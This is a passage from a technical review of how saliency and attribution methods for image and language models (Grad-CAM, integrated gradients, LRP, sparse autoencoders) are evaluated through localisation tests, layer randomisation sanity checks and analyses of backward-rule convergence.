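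At an earlier layer, the filters above can treat positions differently, so the gradient varies across the map. Suppose one channel has two positions, with gradients of +1 and −1 and activations of 3 and 0. If the layers above are linear over this range, the first position contributed 3 to the output and the second contributed 0. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a score of 0. Grad-CAM can also get the sign wrong. If the gradients are −1 and +3 and the activations are the same, the average gradient is +1 and the first position gets a score of +3, although that position lowered the output by 3.

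*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) traces the problem to using a single weight per channel. Each channel can then add only a scaled copy of its activations to the map, either positive or negative. HiResCAM removes the averaging and multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position before adding up the channels. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues present Layer-CAM, which is designed to produce maps at several layers. It also keeps the positions separate but first sets negative gradients to zero. In the first example, both methods give the correct scores of 3 and 0. If the second activation were 2 instead of 0, the contributions would be 3 and −2. HiResCAM would give both values, while Layer-CAM would give 3 and 0 and miss the evidence against the class.

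Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that Grad-CAM averages the gradient across positions, which cancels its oscillations. HiResCAM and Layer-CAM keep the positions separate, so they preserve the gradient's noise along with its location.

### What a late layer costs

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has a 7 × 7 grid of positions for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square. Software usually enlarges the attribution map to the size of the photograph and interpolates between cells, which makes the map look smooth but adds no detail.

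A position can also depend on pixels far outside its own cell. The region that can affect it, called its receptive field, grows with every convolution and pooling step. In VGG19, a plain network with 16 convolutional layers, the final receptive field is 252 pixels wide, wider than the whole image. Units often respond mainly to the centre of this region, so the enlarged map is usually a reasonable guide to location. But the derivation above is exact only for activations in the last layer, not for pixels.

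### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient methods at the input. Comparing the results directly is unfair because Grad-CAM has to explain only the pooling step and the classifier. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele therefore tested each method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), they extended the work to seven convolutional networks, all designed in 2017 or earlier, the deepest of which was ResNet152.

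Three tests used images arranged in a 2 × 2 grid. The network had classified each image individually with at least 99% confidence.

- **GridPG** uses four images of different classes. For the logit of one class, the score is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the matching image. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. The network processes the whole grid, so any of the images can affect the logit. If two of them show different breeds of dog, the network may really use features of one as evidence for the other, and the test would count a correct attribution as a mistake.
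- **DiFull** removes this ambiguity. The network processes each image separately, and each image has its own classifier, so the other three cannot affect the logit at all. Any attribution to them is definitely wrong. The top-left and bottom-right images belong to the same class, which shows whether a method highlights anything that looks like the class or only what the classifier used.
- **DiPart** also has a classifier for each image, but the network processes the grid as a whole. An image can affect its neighbour's classifier near their shared border, where receptive fields overlap. The results were close to those on DiFull.

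The table summarises Rao and colleagues' findings. Occlusion slides a blank square over the input or activation map and records the change in output. RISE does the same with many random masks.

| Method | GridPG, input | GridPG, middle | GridPG, final layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Near random | Poor | Good | Near perfect at all layers |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Good | Good | Good | Near perfect at all layers |
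| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Good | Worse than GridPG at the final layer |
| Occlusion | Weakest of the three layers | Better | Best | Good, slightly lower at later layers |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Integrated gradients and gradient times input improved steadily at layers closer to the output in all seven networks. At the final layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from the layer at which people apply it. Grad-CAM did poorly except near the final layer. At the input of VGG19, it mostly highlighted edges in all four images, and its median score was below that of a uniform map.

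Plain gradients did not improve in the same way. As the derivation above shows, the gradient is the same at every position in the five networks with global average pooling straight after the final layer. A gradient map is therefore uniform, and information about location has to come from the activations.

### Why the same method can fail GridPG and pass DiFull

At the input, gradient times input scores near random on GridPG but near perfect on DiFull. On DiFull, the gradient for a disconnected image is exactly zero, so any noise in the map stays inside the correct image. Passing DiFull is therefore necessary for a method, but it cannot show whether the scores within the correct image are accurate.

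On GridPG, every image has nonzero gradients, and the score counts only positive values. Suppose the correct image has positive scores totaling 55 and negative scores totaling −45, while each of the other three has 50 and −50. Only the correct image has a net effect, but its GridPG score is 55/(55 + 150), or 0.27. Adding up the scores within each image before discarding negative values would give 10, 0, 0 and 0, for a perfect score of 1. An attribution can therefore score close to random even when its total for each image is correct, because of noise that averaging over a larger area would cancel.

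Grad-CAM does poorly on DiFull because it averages gradients across positions. In the final layer, the gradient is nonzero at the positions of the top-left image and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages these values into a single weight for each channel and applies it to the whole grid, so the map also highlights the bottom-right image of the same class. The randomisation test does not catch this error, because Grad-CAM's maps do change when a network's weights are randomised. Layer-CAM has no averaging step and scored near perfectly on DiFull, but on GridPG its maps at the input were as weak and noisy as those from other gradient methods.

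LRP's high scores also depend heavily on its settings. The version in the table passes relevance back only along positive contributions, so the sign of the scores at the final layer carries through to the input. Rao and colleagues think this is why it localises well. Another variant has a parameter γ that controls how strongly it favours positive contributions, and its maps at the input localised poorly when γ was 0.01 or below.

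They also built a network in which LRP fails DiFull completely. They added two units that collected activations from the disconnected images and cancelled each other out, so the network's output stayed the same. LRP passed relevance back through the positive unit but not the negative one, and so put nearly all of the relevance on images that had no influence on the output.

### Blurring the map

If noise cancels over a larger area, blurring a finished map should help. Rao and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur, which needs no extra runs of the network, to maps from the input layer. With a wide enough blur, integrated gradients at the input of VGG19 scored higher on GridPG than Grad-CAM at the final layer. The two methods also became more likely to do well or badly on the same images, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on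 ResNet152.

The blur that produced these correlations had a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, the width of one cell in ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid. A map from the input layer can therefore match one from a late layer in localisation, but only after blurring removes much of the detail that was the reason for using the input layer. The blur also spread some attribution across the borders between images, which slightly lowered the scores on DiFull.

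Blurring improved gradient times input much less on ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which centres values around zero and so makes the sign of each input nearly random. When they tested a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, the improvement from blurring disappeared there too. Skip connections and batch normalisation should reduce shattering, yet networks with these features gained less from blurring. Shattered gradients therefore can't explain all of the poor scores at the input, and GridPG is not a measure of shattering.

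### Newer networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as tokens. Wróbel and colleagues ran GridPG on four such models, with attributions computed at the input. Gradient times input scored 30% to 33%, and SmoothGrad did almost no better at 30% to 34%. Integrated gradients scored 32% to 40%. These results are not far above the 25% expected from a uniform map, so the failure that Rao and colleagues found at the input of convolutional networks also occurs in vision transformers.

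Wróbel and colleagues offer a different explanation for the noise. Many operations in a transformer multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input, such as an attention weight. If f(x) = φ(x) · x, the derivative is φ(x) + φ′(x) · x. The first term is the factor the network applied, and the second reflects how that factor would change with x. For example, if φ(x) = 1 + 0.01 · sin(1000x), the factor stays within 1% of 1, but near x = 1 the second term swings between about −10 and +10 and dominates the gradient.

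Their method, DAVE, drops the second term and averages the rest over 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. It scored 51% to 66% on GridPG, compared with 37% to 58% for AttnLRP, a version of LRP designed for attention. However, dropping the second term removes any effect that an input has by changing where the model attends. GridPG can't show whether this matters, because it measures only where the attribution falls. Its scores are also harder to interpret on a transformer, where attention can carry content from any patch to any other.

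Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven newer models, using 1,000 photographs with outlined objects. The table shows the share of attribution that fell inside the outline for four of the models. A random map would score 0.18. Swin-B restricts attention to local windows, and EfficientViT-B2 replaces the attention softmax with a linear formula that takes less compute. VarGrad uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but maps the variance of the gradients instead of their average.

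| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

SmoothGrad helped on all four models, unlike on GridPG. Finding an object against its background is easier than telling which of four objects supports a class, as GridPG requires. VarGrad's results also suggest that gradient noise is not spread evenly over the image. The gradients fluctuated more on the object than elsewhere, so the fluctuations carry some information about its location.

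Grad-CAM scored barely above random on EfficientViT-B2, even though that model has the same 7 × 7 final grid as Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues found that its final activations varied much less from place to place, which they attribute to linear attention mixing information from the whole image into every position. Grad-CAM therefore works well at a late layer only if the activations there still differ by location. On ViT-B/16, it cannot use the very last layer because the classifier takes only a single extra token as input, so the patch positions after the final block have a gradient of zero. Nishankar and colleagues had to take their map from the start of that block.

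The choice of measure can hide how coarse these maps are. On Swin-B, the highest point of Grad-CAM's map fell inside the object's bounding box for every photograph, compared with about 60% of the time for a randomly chosen point. But only 51% of the attribution was inside the object's outline. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reduced the effect of resolution by averaging every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels, which brought the leading methods' results closer together. Grad-CAM, Layer-CAM and a form of LRP then performed best on ResNet-50, while two forms of LRP performed best on ViT-B/16.

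Nishankar and colleagues used one layer per model for Grad-CAM, and Wróbel and colleagues scored only the input. Neither group compared layers, so the steady improvement towards the output that Rao and colleagues measured may not hold for vision transformers.

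## Randomising layers to test whether an explanation depends on them

Localisation tests check where an attribution falls. A method that outlined the main object in every photograph would score well on some of these tests even if it ignored the network's weights. The layer randomisation test is designed to detect this failure.

### How the test works

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues describe three versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*:

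- **Cascading randomisation** gives the output layer new random weights, then the layer below it as well, and so on until the whole network is random. For the image classifier Inception-v3 this took 17 steps, one per block of layers. After each step, the researcher recomputes the map for the same image and compares it with the original.
- **Independent randomisation** gives one layer random weights and leaves all the others as trained.
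- **Label randomisation** trains a second network of the same design on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images, because there was no real relationship to learn.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed on the signed scores and the other on their absolute values. A correlation of 1 means the two maps rank the pixels in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. The fourth correlates the directions of edges in the two maps, using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). Comparing real maps with random ones gave averages within 0.005 of zero on all four measures, so a high value indicates similarity.

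### Which methods passed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed during the cascade, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers were random, on every architecture and dataset tested. Guided Backpropagation follows the ordinary gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map. For one X-ray from a contest on estimating children's ages, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a completely random one.

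In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception-v3 had been randomised. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values also indicated that the maps were similar to the originals. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Pixels that had counted for the class now often counted against it, which someone looking only at the outlines would miss.

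Independent randomisation gave similar results. Training on shuffled labels substantially changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still had positive scores across most of a handwritten digit and could have been mistaken for real explanations.

### The choice of similarity measure

Grad-CAM's pass depends on how the maps are compared, because on Inception-v3 its SSIM stayed as high as that of the two failing methods. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar conflict between measures for the built-in explanation map of a vision transformer tested on medical images. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

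Cosine similarity is misleading here because the map is smooth and has no negative values. The scores (1.2, 1, 1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1, 1, 1.2) have their highest and lowest patches swapped, yet their cosine similarity is 0.96.

Another option is to compare the backward calculations instead of the maps. *Playing the network backward* treats a backward pass as a distribution over routes through the network and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance separated trained networks from randomised ones even when the maps looked alike. The comparison is useful for studying a method, but it doesn't help someone who has only the map.

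### Why some maps look like edge detection

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled maps from several attribution methods, especially Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the parts of an object that people would consider relevant, so an edge map can easily be mistaken for an explanation of the prediction.

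They show how this can happen in a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter to a greyscale image, passes the result through ReLUs and adds everything up. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose ReLUs are active:

∂F/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aₖ · wₖ, where aₖ is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 otherwise

In a uniform region, the nine ReLUs that depend on a pixel are either all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, only some of them are active and the gradient differs, so edges appear in the map even when the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to deeper convolutional networks, but they do not prove it.

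### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input and integrated gradients can preserve the outlines of an image for a simpler reason: they multiply by the pixel values, which randomising the network leaves unchanged. Here are four pixels with a baseline of zero:

| Pixel value | Gradient before | Gradient after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
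| 8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −3.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute gradients before and after randomisation have a rank correlation of 0. For the absolute products it is 0.8, because the two bright pixels still rank highest and the black pixel stays at zero. Keeping the signs of the products lowers it to 0.2. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied whole images by random numbers in place of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated the result. The effect was strongest for images that are mostly black, such as handwritten digits.

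*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the factor (x − x′) by computing integrated gradients with and without it. On an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third step of the cascade, while the maps with it still showed the image. SSIM was about half as high without the factor.

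Multiplying by the input is legitimate in itself, since a pixel's contribution depends on its value as well as on the gradient. Some of the similarity after randomisation is therefore correct. But recognisable outlines are not evidence that the network used the object, because they would appear even if it hadn't. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the input factor, which takes little extra work.

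They also tested BERT, a transformer language model, after training it to label sentences as positive or negative. When they randomised layers, the median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero, with or without the factor. They say this is because embeddings lack the strong spatial patterns of images, and because a token's score is a sum over all the dimensions of its embedding, in which positive and negative values can cancel.

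Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attributions are more sensitive to randomisation on text than on images. But their main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, and cosine similarity takes signs into account. When they used signed rank correlation on images, it also fell close to zero after the first step. Some of the difference between text and images may therefore come from the measures.

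### Why noise can pass

Ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation can disagree with ranking them by how well they identify regions that affect the model's output when altered. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) replaced the highest-ranked patches of photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP, whose maps changed least under randomisation, predicted the important patches much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

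One cause is that SSIM rewards noise. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. With variances of 1, a covariance of 0.5 and C = 0.01, the factor is 0.50. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the factor drops to 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed averages and non-negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. A method that returned random numbers and never looked at the network would therefore get the best possible score.

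A gradient map from a deep network may change during the cascade because it depends on the learned weights, because it is noisy, or both. Researchers cannot tell which from the SSIM score, so ranking methods by this test favours noisy ones.

### What remains after the upper layers become random

Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised but the lower layers keep their trained weights. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whatever their weights. In VGG-16, they kept the layers up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. The LRP maps still marked lakes and grass as irrelevant, and the outlines of a fish and a golf ball remained visible.

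Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of activations, equal in number, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. By a theorem in the same paper, if the large activations make a positive total contribution, the chance that the small ones contribute at least as much is at most about 6%. If there are four times as many small activations as large ones, the chance is at most about 12%. The random weights change the output, but the regions with large activations will probably still contribute most of it.

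Skip connections preserve even more of the signal, because part of it bypasses the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last stage of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map hardly changed, since most of the relevance went through the skip connection. This was the right result, because the network's output was also partly preserved.

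These arguments explain much of the similarity in the middle of a cascade, but they are weaker at the end, when every layer is random. At that point only the image and the architecture remain, so an unchanged map cannot reveal anything the network learned. Binder and colleagues agree that randomising the weights should change the explanation, but they recommend using the test only to decide whether there is any effect. They acknowledge that their blurring test is also imperfect because it produces unusual images.

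### Changing the order and removing the noise

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) ran the cascade in both directions on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either direction. But similarity fell faster when they started at the input, even for Guided Backpropagation and an LRP rule that uses only positive contributions. Both had seemed almost unaffected when the cascade started at the output.

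Both directions end with the same fully random network, so the order can affect only the intermediate results. The contrast suggests that these two methods depend more on early layers than on late ones, because their backward rules lose information about the later layers. Methods that only run the network on altered inputs may be less affected by the order. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested one such method, using 1,000 masks, and its maps lost their structure at the first step in both directions.

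Hedström and colleagues also propose two revised versions of the original test, which is also called the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. This made maps from gradient methods more similar before and after randomisation, but hardly changed the similarity for Guided Backpropagation. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise in single maps therefore explains some of the gap, but most of it remained.

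Efficient MPRT compares only the trained and the fully random network. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins, computes the entropy H of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase:

score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

If the entropy rises from 3.0 to 3.6, the score is 0.2. A method that always returns uniform random numbers starts near the maximum entropy of about 4.6 and stays there, so it scores about 0. The score therefore no longer favours noise, but a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. The highlighted region could move from the dog to the background, and the map would still score 0 if its histogram stayed the same.

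No method ranked best across all four combinations of network and dataset in this test. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the earlier order, and random attributions sometimes still beat LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests themselves from 0 to 1. One of the revised tests was best in all 16 comparisons, often by a small margin, but the highest score was only 0.74. The maps from every attribution method they examined changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so every method passed if the map only had to depend on the weights at all.

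### Interpreting a result for one layer

Suppose a researcher gives only layer 5 of a ten-layer network random weights. There are three cases to distinguish:

- **The output changes but the map does not.** On these inputs, the map is insensitive to the weights of layer 5, so it cannot help anyone find out what that layer learned. It may still depend on other layers, and it may still highlight pixels that matter.
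- **Neither changes.** The test is inconclusive, because an accurate map should also have stayed the same.
- **The map changes.** The method is sensitive to those weights, directly or through the activations they produce. Its scores may still be wrong, as Grad-CAM's were on the DiFull test.

Randomising layers cumulatively from the output gives less information about layer 5 than randomising that layer alone, because layers 6 to 10 are already random when the cascade reaches it. If the map lost all similarity to the original at layer 10, the later steps cannot show whether it also depended on layer 5. If the map stayed the same until layer 5, it was insensitive to the combined change in layers 6 to 10. Any claim about a single layer therefore requires randomising only that layer.

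The result can also depend on the layer where the method is applied. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a form of LRP that separates a network into streams with non-negative weights. Its maps on VGG16 hardly changed after randomisation, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper cites exploding values in the backward pass as the reason the maps were insensitive to the last three layers. SplitLRP was more sensitive when applied at layer 26 than at early layers.

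### Random models and sparse autoencoders

Other interpretability methods besides heatmaps can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects examples from several areas, including circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores their directions. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses.

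In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the randomisation test to check this hope. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

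For each autoencoder, a larger language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and used those descriptions to predict which tokens would activate each feature. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the accuracy curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models.

The features still differed in how widely their activations were spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if those features were more abstract, but stayed low in the random models, with features that responded to a single word such as "papers". These features are easy to describe because the word is already in the input, and random layers can preserve that information. A high description score therefore doesn't show that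 a layer learned anything, especially an early layer, where trained features are also close to single tokens.

Checking only whether the features change would not work either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random seeds and found that only 30% of the features were shared. A randomisation test on features therefore has to show that randomising the model changes them more than changing the autoencoder's seed does.

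In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. The table shows their results for a common type of autoencoder at two of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

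| Autoencoder | Reconstruction, layer 12 | Editing, layer 12 | Reconstruction, layer 19 | Editing, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.720 | 0.887 | 0.512 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.785 | 0.728 | 0.812 | 0.509 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.493 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.641 | 0.562 | 0.492 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures cannot certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The strength of the evidence varies by layer. At layer 12, fixing the decoder at random values lowers the editing score by 0.17, so the measure detects some learning. At layer 19, all four scores are within 0.02 of each other, and editing barely distinguishes a trained autoencoder from a random one. For identifying a concept from a single feature, the gap is instead larger at layer 19, where the fully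 trained version scores 0.08 higher than the one with a random decoder, compared with 0.03 higher at layer 12.

The second row of the table is also weaker evidence than it appears. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, which is enough to carry a good deal of learned information. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces the highest possible similarity to such a feature to about 0.31. With that stricter minimum, the editing score at layer 12 was 0.681, still close to that of the fully trained version.

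## Backward rules that lose information about later layers

Some attribution methods produce nearly the same map for every class, and randomising the network's last layers barely changes it. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) traced this behaviour to the arithmetic of the backward pass. They used a version of LRP to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (a measure based on absolute differences) was only 0.00037.

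### Why different starting signals end up alike

The version of LRP in this example uses the z⁺-rule, which passes relevance back only to inputs that made a positive contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

As in the basic rule, zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight into unit j. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Two other methods for image networks, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, use the same rule.

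For a given input, each layer's rule amounts to a matrix with no negative entries. Each column shows how the relevance of one upper unit spreads over the units below. To get the relevance at a low layer, the method multiplies the starting signal by the matrices of all the layers above.

Suppose every layer has the matrix A = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], written row by row. Relevance that starts at class 1 is finally distributed in proportion to the first column of the product of the layers' matrices, and relevance that starts at class 2 in proportion to the second column. The table shows both columns and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It also shows the same results for B = [[2, 1], [−1, 1]], which differs from A only in the sign of one entry.

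| Layers | Columns for A | Cosine | Columns for B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.949 | (2, −1) and (1, 1) | 0.316 |
| 2 | (5, 3) and (3, 2) | 0.9989 | (3, −3) and (3, 0) | 0.707 |
| 3 | (13, 8) and (8, 5) | 0.99998 | (3, −6) and (6, −3) | 0.800 |
| 6 | (233, 144) and (144, 89) | 1.00000 | (−27, 0) and (0, −27) | 0 |

After three layers of A, the first unit has 61.9% of the relevance if the signal started at class 1 and 61.5% if it started at class 2, which is too close to tell the two maps apart. The real z⁺-rule also divides each column by its sum to keep the total constant, but it gives similar values of 60.2% and 59.7%. With B, the cosine never rises above 0.8, regardless of the number of layers.

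Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix cγᵀ. Multiplying any starting vector v by this matrix gives (γᵀv) · c, so v can change only the size and sign of the result. Each new column is a positive mixture of the earlier columns and lies between them, so the range of possible directions narrows with every layer.

The proof assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they are never nonzero in the same row, so the two upper units pass relevance to separate lower units. This happens with 1 × 1 convolutions, where different positions share no inputs, so the signals converge only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so the signals converge across the image, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

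The theorem is about infinitely many layers, but convergence can happen within a few. When Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

Matrices with negative entries can avoid convergence, but they don't always. With [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], the cosine between the two classes' maps is −0.99998 after three layers, so the maps are nearly the same but with opposite signs.

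### Measuring convergence in trained networks

Cosine similarity convergence (CSC) measures how much of the starting signal a backward rule preserves. The researcher applies the rule twice, each time replacing the relevance at a layer near the output with a different random vector, and computes the cosine similarity between the two results at each lower layer. Unlike the layer randomisation test, CSC leaves the network's weights unchanged.

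Sixt and colleagues measured CSC on a six-layer network trained on small images, on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, using 200 images and five random vectors per image. The similarity rose to at least 0.99 for every method except DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule, though one LRP setting, discussed below, converged less strongly on VGG-16. The median for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so the problem doesn't require a very deep network.

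In convolutional layers, they calculated the similarity separately at each position. A value of 1 therefore means that the mix of channels at a position no longer depends on the starting signal, but the total relevance can still vary between positions. They compared whole maps by generating one for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class. The two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

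A low CSC is not evidence of accuracy. Gradient times input, for example, doesn't converge, but its maps can be too noisy to use. A map from a converging method can still be useful. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and there is little evidence for a competing class. The map can show where those features are, but not how the last layers weighted them.

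### Which rules converge

Most LRP rules for a linear layer differ in how they treat negative contributions. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 receives contributions of 6 and −4. All the rules in the table conserve the total of 2 but divide it differently. The γ-rule adds γ times the positive part of each contribution before calculating the shares. The αβ-rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1.

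| Rule | Relevance passed back | Convergence in the tests by Sixt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 and −4 | No |
| γ = 1 | 3 and −1 | Not tested |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 10 and −8 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 and −2 | Yes |
| z⁺-rule (α = 1, β = 0) | 2 and 0 | Yes, as the theorem predicts |

The basic rule avoids convergence because, like gradient times input, it keeps the signs of the weights. The setting α = 2, β = 1 also keeps negative contributions but gives them too little influence to prevent convergence. Raising α to 5 and β to 4 helps on VGG-16 but makes the maps noisier.

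DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it tracks positive and negative relevance separately, and negative weights move relevance from one to the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this exchange, each passed through its own chain of non-negative matrices, and the method converged as the theorem predicts.

The theorem doesn't cover every method that failed. Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and RectGrad remove negative or small gradients during the backward pass, so no fixed matrix describes that pass. PatternAttribution, which estimates from data which part of each unit's input carries signal, also converged in the tests, but the explanation for this rests partly on measurements of a single set of patterns.

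### Using different rules at different depths

LRP's developers don't recommend using the z⁺-rule for a whole network. In 2019, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, including several of those developers, recommended the basic rule for the fully connected layers at the end and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers below them.

Sixt and colleagues found that this only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, the signals stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to converge at the first convolution. The last layers could make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but could not change which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, global average pooling gives every position in the final 7 × 7 grid the same starting vector. A few 3 × 3 filters then connect most of the grid, so the signals converged across the whole image.

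This may explain how positive-only LRP could do well in the localisation tests by Rao and colleagues. Finding the right image in a 2 × 2 grid only requires weighting large regions correctly, but identifying which features of a dog's face separate two breeds requires the detail that convergence removes.

Another response is to start the backward pass from a contrast between classes. Contrastive LRP makes one map for the chosen class and one for all the others, scales both to the same total, and subtracts the second from the first. With the matrix A and three layers, this leaves 0.0037 for the first unit and −0.0037 for the second. The separation looks clear when enlarged for display, but it comes from less than half a percent of the relevance. With more layers, the difference shrinks towards rounding error.

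Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation instead introduces negative entries in the final layer. Sixt and colleagues expect adding more fully connected layers below the final layer to make the maps insensitive to the class again. A contrast is a good choice with rules that preserve signs, but it can't recover information the backward rule has already lost.

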